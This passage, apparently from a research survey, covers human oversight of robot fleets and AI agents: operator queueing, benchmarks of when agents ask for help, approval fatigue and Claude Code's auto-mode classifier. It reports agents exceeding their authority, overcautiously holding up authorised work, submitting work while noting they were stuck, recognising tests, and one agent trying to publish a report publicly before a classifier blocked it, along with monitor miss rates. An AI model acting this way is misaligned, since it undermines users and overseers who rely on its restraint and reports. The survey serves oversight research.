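Machines can share a few operators because independent calls spread out over time. In a common-cause surge, one event makes many machines call at once. This happened in San Francisco when a power cut darkened traffic lights and many driverless taxis in one fleet called their operators.

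If new packaging confuses all forty robots and multiplies their calls by ten, the load rises from 1 to 10. That is enough work to keep ten operators constantly busy, and keeping the average wait near 10 seconds would take 12. If the surge lasts 15 minutes, 200 calls arrive. A warehouse with two operators answers 40 of them during the surge and then needs about two hours to clear the other 160. If the robots stop while they wait, only about eight of the forty keep working during the surge.

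Average demand hardly reveals this problem. If such surges take up 1% of working time, they raise the average number of calls by only 9%. Two operators would still be busy little more than half the time, and a manager looking at that figure might consider cutting one. During a surge, though, the two would face five times the work they can do. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) calculates that one operator overseeing ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

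Larger fleets are more exposed to surges in calls. With 4,000 robots, the normal load is 100 calls at once, and if calls are independent, the load would usually stay within about 10% of that. About 115 operators could answer more than nine in ten calls immediately, so the company needs far fewer operators per robot than a smaller fleet would. But a tenfold surge would require 1,000 operators, nearly nine times as many as are on duty.

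Goodall considers an extreme case in which every car in the United States drives itself and needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. Working in shifts, 19,072 remote operators could support them all. On those figures, about 2,400 calls would be in progress on average. But if an emergency lockdown stopped every car then driving in Boston, 147,000 could need an operator at once. The scenario is hypothetical and the rate is old, but a lower rate would make the mismatch worse because there would be fewer operators for the same number of cars in Boston.

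Calls can also bunch together without any outside event. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses a scheme in which a car that foresees a difficulty simulates several possible futures and sends each to a different operator, so one request creates a batch of jobs. If jobs arrive in batches of ten, the number in progress varies more than twice as widely as when they arrive singly at the same average rate. The paper still finds remote support far more efficient than a safety driver in every car, provided planners allow for the batches.

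Hiring enough operators to meet peak demand would leave most of them idle nearly all the time. It may be cheaper to make sure the machines can wait safely, or to let an operator apply one answer to every robot with the same problem.

### Which call to answer first

An operator with several calls waiting has to choose which to answer first. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya and colleagues, 2021) treats this choice as a restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, limited attention has to be divided among options with uncertain rewards. The problem is "restless" when the options keep changing while nobody attends to them, as robots do. A method that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988 gives each robot an index, which is roughly the benefit of helping it now rather than leaving it alone. Operators help the robots with the highest indices. Each index depends only on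 that robot's own situation, so the method remains practical for large fleets.

Fleet-DAgger (Hoque and colleagues, 2022) also ranks robots by priority, but it uses the operators' corrections to retrain the software the whole fleet shares. Costen and colleagues (2024) had robots bid for help in a scheme that also learns how well the operator performs.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that ranking machines one by one can fail when the machines can find answers themselves. In its model, a person has delegated several tasks to software agents, and each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the latest delivery date a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer or do work that does not depend on it. It can also send the person a question, carry on while it waits, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds.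 The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The goal is to minimise the total burden of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

Each failed search makes it more likely that the records do not contain the answer. If p is the probability that they do, and α the chance that one search then finds it, the next search after k failures succeeds with probability

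q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds falls from 30% to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. An agent with nothing else to do should therefore search until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask a person. In one example with these values, it should ask at once if an interruption is no worse than 1.5 periods of delay, but only after three failures if an interruption is as bad as eight periods of delay.

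An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because it can keep working while the manager answers, but searching for the answer itself would take time from that work. In one example, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one unit of work left. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number the manager answers while lowering the total cost. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

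Wang and colleagues use an example with three tasks to prove that no score computed from each task separately can always identify the best question to answer next.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the total expected cost is 6.100 if the manager answers A first and 6.135 if the manager answers B first, so A should come first. When C joins them, the cost is 7.650 with A first and 7.360 with B first, so B should come first, even though A and B haven't changed. This is because A will probably find its own answer while the manager is answering B, which leaves the manager free for C, whereas B and C will probably both still need the manager after A is answered. No fixed score can therefore rank A and B correctly in both cases.

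Solving the whole problem exactly is practical only for a few tasks, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The Pairwise Coordination Policy that Wang and colleagues propose solves only single tasks and pairs. Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task i when it has the manager to itself, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest cost of tasks i and j when they share the manager. The price of sharing is

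Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

The policy estimates the future cost of all the tasks by adding up every Vᵢ and every Δᵢⱼ. In each period, it picks the actions with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost. For instance, if two tasks can only wait for a manager who is available half the time, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average. If each period of that delay adds 1 to the cost, sharing the manager adds 2 on average.

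In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the pairwise policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% above it at worst. Its average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order. Most of this reduction came from weighing searches against questions well within each task. A simpler policy that did this but ignored competition for the manager had a cost only 1.24% above the optimum. Competition matters more when there are more tasks. The pairwise policy's advantage over the simpler one rose from about 2% with four tasks to 12% with 48.

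The researchers also had language-model agents choose suppliers under each policy, with a script that played the manager and always gave the right answer. When searching was expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11% compared with the simpler one if the manager was rarely available, and nothing if the manager was always available.

The theory, too, assumes that every answer is correct, so e in the cost-of-asking rule is zero. If a real manager made mistakes while searches stayed reliable, the policy would send the manager too many questions. The policy also needs a good estimate of how often the manager is available. When the researchers set this estimate 20 percentage points too low, the simpler policy did slightly better.

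### Taking control back and returning it

Wang's manager answers a question and moves on, but sometimes a supervisor has to take over an agent's work for a while and then decide when to hand it back. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) bases this decision on the agent's recent errors. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result can lead it into another mistake.

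They describe this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In a simple version, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ a × exp(−b(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the normal rate, tᵢ is the time of each past incident, a is the jump each one causes, and b is how quickly the effect fades. Suppose an agent normally has 0.2 incidents an hour, each incident adds 1 to the rate, and that increase halves every 30 minutes. Right after two incidents in quick succession, the rate is 2.2 an hour, eleven times the normal rate. After two hours without another incident, it is about 0.3. Two agents whose work looks equally good now may therefore need very different amounts of supervision.

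In the model, a human in control works on the project with AI assistance and decides how carefully to check it. Checking weakens the chain of errors. The model penalizes human control more than AI control and adds a penalty for every handover. The researchers trained a policy by trial and error in a simulator to choose how urgently to switch, with higher scores being better. When the AI started in control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout and −93.3 for an approximately optimal policy with full information. When the human started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for never handing over and −94.2 for the approximately optimal policy.

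When the researchers raised the cost of the human's time from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard value, the human's share of control fell from 76% to 14% in runs that began with the AI in control. Incidents increased and the quality of the finished work fell. The model has only one agent, but this result matters for shared supervisors because waiting calls from other agents also raise the cost of a supervisor's time. A supervisor with a full queue should therefore take control less often, which leads to more incidents and lower-quality work.

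The evidence that agents' errors cluster is limited. In two sets of agent records, knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones, but one test had only 52 incidents, and their labels were provisional. Yan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which earlier errors made language models less accurate on later steps, except for models that reasoned before answering. The theoretical model also assumes that the human is reliable and notices incidents promptly. It sets only the rate of switching, and the exact moment is random, so it cannot serve as an emergency stop.

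### What the models leave out

The queueing example assumes that each call takes 45 seconds, however little the operator knows about the robot's situation. *FleetScape* (2026), which used fan-out to choose drone fleets for a study, allowed pilots 5 seconds to grasp the situation on top of 33 seconds of manual control. If a warehouse operator needs an extra 30 seconds to understand the camera image, the load from forty robots rises from 1 to 1.67. With two operators, the average wait rises from 15 seconds to nearly three minutes. If one answer in ten is also wrong and the robot has to call again, the wait reaches seven and a half minutes. If nobody notices the wrong answers, the robots act on them instead of calling again, so the queue stays shorter.

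Fatigue makes both problems worse, since tired operators may take longer and make more mistakes, which lengthens the queue and tires them further. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models approval fatigue as the depletion of a limited supply of attention, and argues that a program that escalates five hundred actions a day can lead to worse outcomes than one that escalates five. Its results come from modelling rather than experiments on people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can exist long before a failure reveals it.

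Waiting times alone can make saturation look like good performance. A person who approves every prompt in two seconds, without scrutiny, can clear 1,800 an hour and will almost never have a queue.

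## Tests of whether robots and AI agents ask at the right time

The formulas for asking and queueing assume that a machine can tell when it needs help. Researchers test this by giving machines tasks with known answers and counting successes and calls for help. They count both because a robot that called a person at every step would nearly always succeed but save no one any work.

### Robots

In 2023, Ren and colleagues tested their system KnowNo on simulated and real robots. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In one test, a simulated arm moved blocks and bowls according to vague instructions, such as to move "a few" blocks. In 200 trials per method for each of three kinds of ambiguity, KnowNo stayed closer overall to the target success rate of 85% than five alternatives, one of which was simply to ask the language model whether it was certain.

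With the real robots, the main comparison was with a method that uses the model's confidence without adjusting it. This method adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a limit, and calls a person if it has added more than one option. The researchers set the limit so that both methods chose correct plans equally often, which left the number of calls as the main difference.

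| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting toy food | Confidence at face value | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting toy food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen errands | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen errands | Confidence at face value | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen errands | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

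KnowNo reduced calls for help by 14 percentage points in both tests. But the researchers had deliberately made the tasks ambiguous, and the sorting robot still called at least once in 92% of its 50 trials, so a helper had to be available almost throughout. The kitchen robot finished fewer tasks than it planned correctly because KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan, not the arm's ability to carry it out. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward some answer letters, 87% of plans were still correct, but the call rate rose from 67% to 86%.

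Later work has focused on estimating uncertainty better. Introspective planning aims to match a robot's uncertainty to the ambiguity in the task, and *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) combines more than one estimate. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) describes a small separate program trained to decide when a robot in unfamiliar surroundings should call for help. The best version raised a success score weighted by how direct the robot's path was by 20%, with a human interaction ratio of 21%.

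KnowNo assumes that it has an accurate written description of the scene. For a robot picking parts from a jumbled bin, getting that description is often the main difficulty. In *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions* (Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues, 2016), a Baxter robot measured its confidence that it had correctly identified a part and the part's position and orientation. If the measure predicted a failure, the robot called a remote operator before attempting the pick.

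When one operator serves many robots, the system also has to choose which robot gets help. In *To ask for help or not to ask*, Papallas and Dogar (2022) simulated a warehouse where twenty robots reached onto cluttered shelves and pushed objects aside to grasp a target object. The operator suggested a general move, and the robot worked out the exact path. The system used data from the robots' motion planning to predict which robots needed help most, and the fleet performed better than without predictions. Papallas and Dogar also found a limit to how many robots one person could guide effectively, as fan-out theory would suggest.

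### Noticing that something is missing

Researchers usually test software agents by taking a task the agent can do, removing some of the instructions and giving the agent a way to ask for them. *LHAW* (2026) describes a procedure for doing this with long tasks. It selects tasks on which agents make good progress with full instructions, so that a later drop in performance reflects the missing details rather than a lack of skill.

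*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. Each contains three to five "blockers", which are missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictions. One query, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a language model playing a colleague, which answers questions about a blocker and replies "irrelevant question" to any others. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent passed in at least one of three attempts.

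| Model | Database tasks: full information | Database tasks: had to ask | Blockers it asked about | Software tasks: full information | Software tasks: had to ask | Blockers it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

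These pass rates understate how well the agents asked, because an agent needed the answer to every blocker to pass. The database tasks had four blockers on average. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each one would ask about all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. Still, only 26% to 57% of the agents' questions targeted a blocker, depending on the model and the kind of task.

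Agents found most of the blockers only after they had started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not look at the database, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Agents required to ask all their questions at the start would therefore fail to ask about most of what they need to know.

Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The OpenAI models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed gaps in what they knew. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed gaps more often, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. A program that called a person when such remarks appeared might have helped Claude, but it would have done little for an agent that was confidently wrong.

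Training can improve how models ask for help. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers it found. After training, it asked better questions and passed more of the held-out test tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa.

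Newer models do much better. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 80, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77, while GPT-5.4 had 10. The scores appear to be percentages of tasks passed. If so, the arithmetic above implies that the best agents ask about roughly four in five blockers. Some of the improvement may come from changes in the testing, because Claude Opus 4.6 has 38 on the leaderboard but averaged 24% in the paper. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may also have been trained on them.

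Other tests of earlier models found the same weakness. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) used 6,120 multi-turn conversations and found that ten models consistently asked too few questions. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), coding agents struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, but when instructions were incomplete, interacting with the user improved the agents' performance by up to 74%.

One remedy is to use separate agents to look for missing information and to do the task. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?* with agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Together, the agents solved 69.4% of coding tasks with incomplete instructions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and they asked few questions on simple tasks. *CONTRA* (2026) argues that this method still often misses necessary questions. Its alternative is to search broadly for possible questions, then filter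 out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, this approach had the best balance between missed and unnecessary questions for all four coding agents tested.

Asking more often doesn't guarantee better results. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. On information tasks, where the users left the most unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated. Among attempts at the same task, those in which the agent asked a question scored higher than those without one for four models and lower for five.

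Errors by the simulated users partly explain the low scores, since 9% of their answers contradicted the task. Cases with a contradictory answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others, though the contradictory answers may not explain the whole difference.

### When the answer arrives

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how useful an answer is at different points in a task. They prevented the agent from asking and supplied the missing information themselves after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent normally needed. The effect of timing was clearest on short tasks that require software tools. The table gives the share of these tasks that agents passed in at least one of three attempts.

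| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A missing goal affects almost every later step. An agent that builds a quarterly report on calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters has to start again. A missing data source affects fewer steps, and the agent can sometimes find it by exploring. The figures come from 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for data sources, so small differences between rows mean little.

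A late answer can still help an agent on some kinds of work. In coding tests by Gulati and colleagues, learning the goal after 90% of the steps raised the pass rate from 46% to 71%. This contradicts their conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no clarification at all.

The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask questions freely. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers say that no model asked at the best time, but the support for this is weak because the sessions used simulated office tasks on which the timing of information about the goal had made no reliable difference. Claude completed 11% of its sessions successfully. GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often but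 completed only 3%. Claude may have asked better questions, but other differences between the models could also explain the gap.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents apply the cost-of-asking rule directly to each question in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points on the researchers' scale of net benefit when the cost of asking was high.

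*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, separates uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. The distinction is useful because users can say which airport they meant but may not know which software command will book the flight. The burden of a question also depends on staffing. Wang and colleagues mention that when staff are short, OpenTable can adjust the thresholds in its customer-service agents' escalation rules.

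### Asking for permission

An agent may have all the facts and still need permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 scenarios and four choices: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent is about to move a thumbnail to the trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

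Three computer-science students also judged every scenario. The models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would not have, and held back in 19% to 29% of those where most would have acted. The students often disagreed with each other, so these figures measure how far the models differed from a small group's opinion. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs (19%), compared with 46% to 71% of pairs for the models. A system can therefore agree with people often without taking into account whether an action is reversible or what is at stake.

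Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often than when it had only judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. To find out whether an agent will ask before deleting files, a developer therefore has to test it on a task that involves deleting them.

Some tests find too much caution, perhaps because the models in them only judge actions and don't carry them out. In the 15,900 trials of *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models decided whether a person had to approve an agent's proposed action. According to Pochampally, they wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. Pochampally also cites *AuthorizationBench*, in which agents carried out tasks and exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Agents that asked the user first exceeded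 their authority less often.

Explicit instructions help agents a great deal in deciding when to ask, which supports the use of fixed triggers. When a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. On action tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user had requested a review first, and in 16% when the user had told them to act.

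### Records of real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines real use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, rather than tasks designed by testers. It uses samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. When Claude stopped itself, it was usually to seek information or judgement rather than permission. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice of approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), obtaining passwords or other access (12%) and getting approval (11%).

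Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as a planning mode may also affect how often it asks. Complex tasks also usually have more steps at which to stop, so an agent that asked at random could show a similar increase.

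Users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns when they were new and in about 9% once they had more experience. Anthropic attributes the increase to experienced users no longer approving each action but watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. They may also give it harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In some of these cases, Claude probably should have asked the user first, but the records cannot show cases in which neither Claude nor the user noticed a problem.

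Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand. The records come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. Code is easy to test, so when an agent fails to ask a question it should have asked, users may notice sooner than they would in law or medicine.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

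A tester can mark a question as necessary only by knowing beforehand what information is missing. Trinh and colleagues accepted a blocker only if it had a single clear answer. In an unfamiliar situation there may be no such answer, or the person asked may not know it. If an agent in Trinh and colleagues' test asks about a real danger that the testers didn't list, the simulated colleague replies that the question is irrelevant and the agent's score falls.

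Robot tests have a similar limit. Ren's robots faced only situations from the same range as the calibration examples, so their success is weak evidence that a warehouse robot would ask for help at the right time when it first encounters a leaking parcel.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Snorkel (2026), which runs the coding benchmark Senior SWE-Bench, looked for signs of this recognition on 50 tasks and found them in 49% of trials with Claude Fable 5, 16.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 2% with GPT-5.5. If an agent recognises that it is being tested on asking for help, it could infer that something is missing and search for it harder than it would in real use. The instructions in HiL-Bench already tell the agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that it should ask about anything it cannot resolve. Records of real use avoid this problem, but nobody has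 marked the moments in them when the agent should have asked for help.

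## Experiments on people who approve, monitor and take over

In most tests of whether agents ask for help, a program simulates the person who answers. Real people get tired, multitask and grow used to saying yes. When an agent asks for permission, this affects how often the reviewer catches requests that should be refused.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous command when asked to approve it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed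 text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of the classifier used in auto mode, a setting in which an AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals also show how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

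| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting a tester veto commands alongside the classifier would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed were harder for people to catch too.

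Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. If an agent attempted 20 dangerous actions, about 2 would get past the classifier and about 17 would get past a human reviewer at the average rates, rising to 19 for the human after 50 prompts. With the costs used earlier for the permission rule (20 for a mistake and 0.50 for a call), a reviewer who catches 13.6% is worth asking only when the agent is less than 82% sure. For a reviewer who catches 5%, the limit is 50%.

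Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the result favours that product. The testers had no stake in the code, and developers protecting their own work would probably catch more harmful commands. But people who know they are being evaluated also tend to be more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%.

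Earlier tests do include false alarms. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier first applies a fast filter, which stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check of the flagged actions then cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The test used 10,000 harmless actions from employees' ordinary work but only 52 dangerous ones, which Claude had attempted in real sessions, so the true miss rate after both steps could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

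Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack three Claude models in auto mode with malicious content, and all 720 attempts failed. However, only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so this result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant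 approval prompts, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that it missed and asks for more independent confirmation.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. When its classifier blocks an action, Claude either looks for a safer alternative or asks the user to approve the action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the time between interruptions is nine times as long as under the old default. The company still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

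### Approval fatigue in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most commands are harmless and even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are better evidence. About 62% of users have at some point either switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

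*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for instance by naming a script without describing what it would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action's harm can depend on what the agent did before, so the action alone may not contain the information needed to judge it.

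Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could matter because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. The figures are self-reports from volunteers, so they are better evidence of differences between developers than of how often anyone misses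 a dangerous command.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead used records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. All the agents received updates during the study, and better code would justify both more approvals and fewer comments.

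Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan comes up once and concerns what users want, which they know better than the agent does. Rejecting it also wastes little because work hasn't started. This suggests that developers should ask their questions at the planning stage where they can.

Many users may have rejected plans simply because they preferred another approach, though, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a danger. A plan also can't list what an agent will improvise later. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, which a user who had read only the plan could not have foreseen. The classifier blocked the attempt.

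### Why reviewers miss errors

Catch rates vary widely with the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, over four times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment.

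Yan used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third concerned something questionable. Rarity alone makes things harder to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A good agent issues dangerous commands even more rarely than that. Yan's figure also depends on whose judgement counts as right, since some participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

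Reviewers often don't notice that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how often they caught defects. Advanced programmers caught 57% and beginners 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people.

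A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These cases come from 18 people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before a visible failure as after it (39% and 40%), so the pattern needs a larger test.

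### Automation bias and combined decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but very experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

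*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which correct AI advice greatly improved the decisions of 223 health professionals, while wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with no advice. Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught a wrong assessment.

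*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23. They beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

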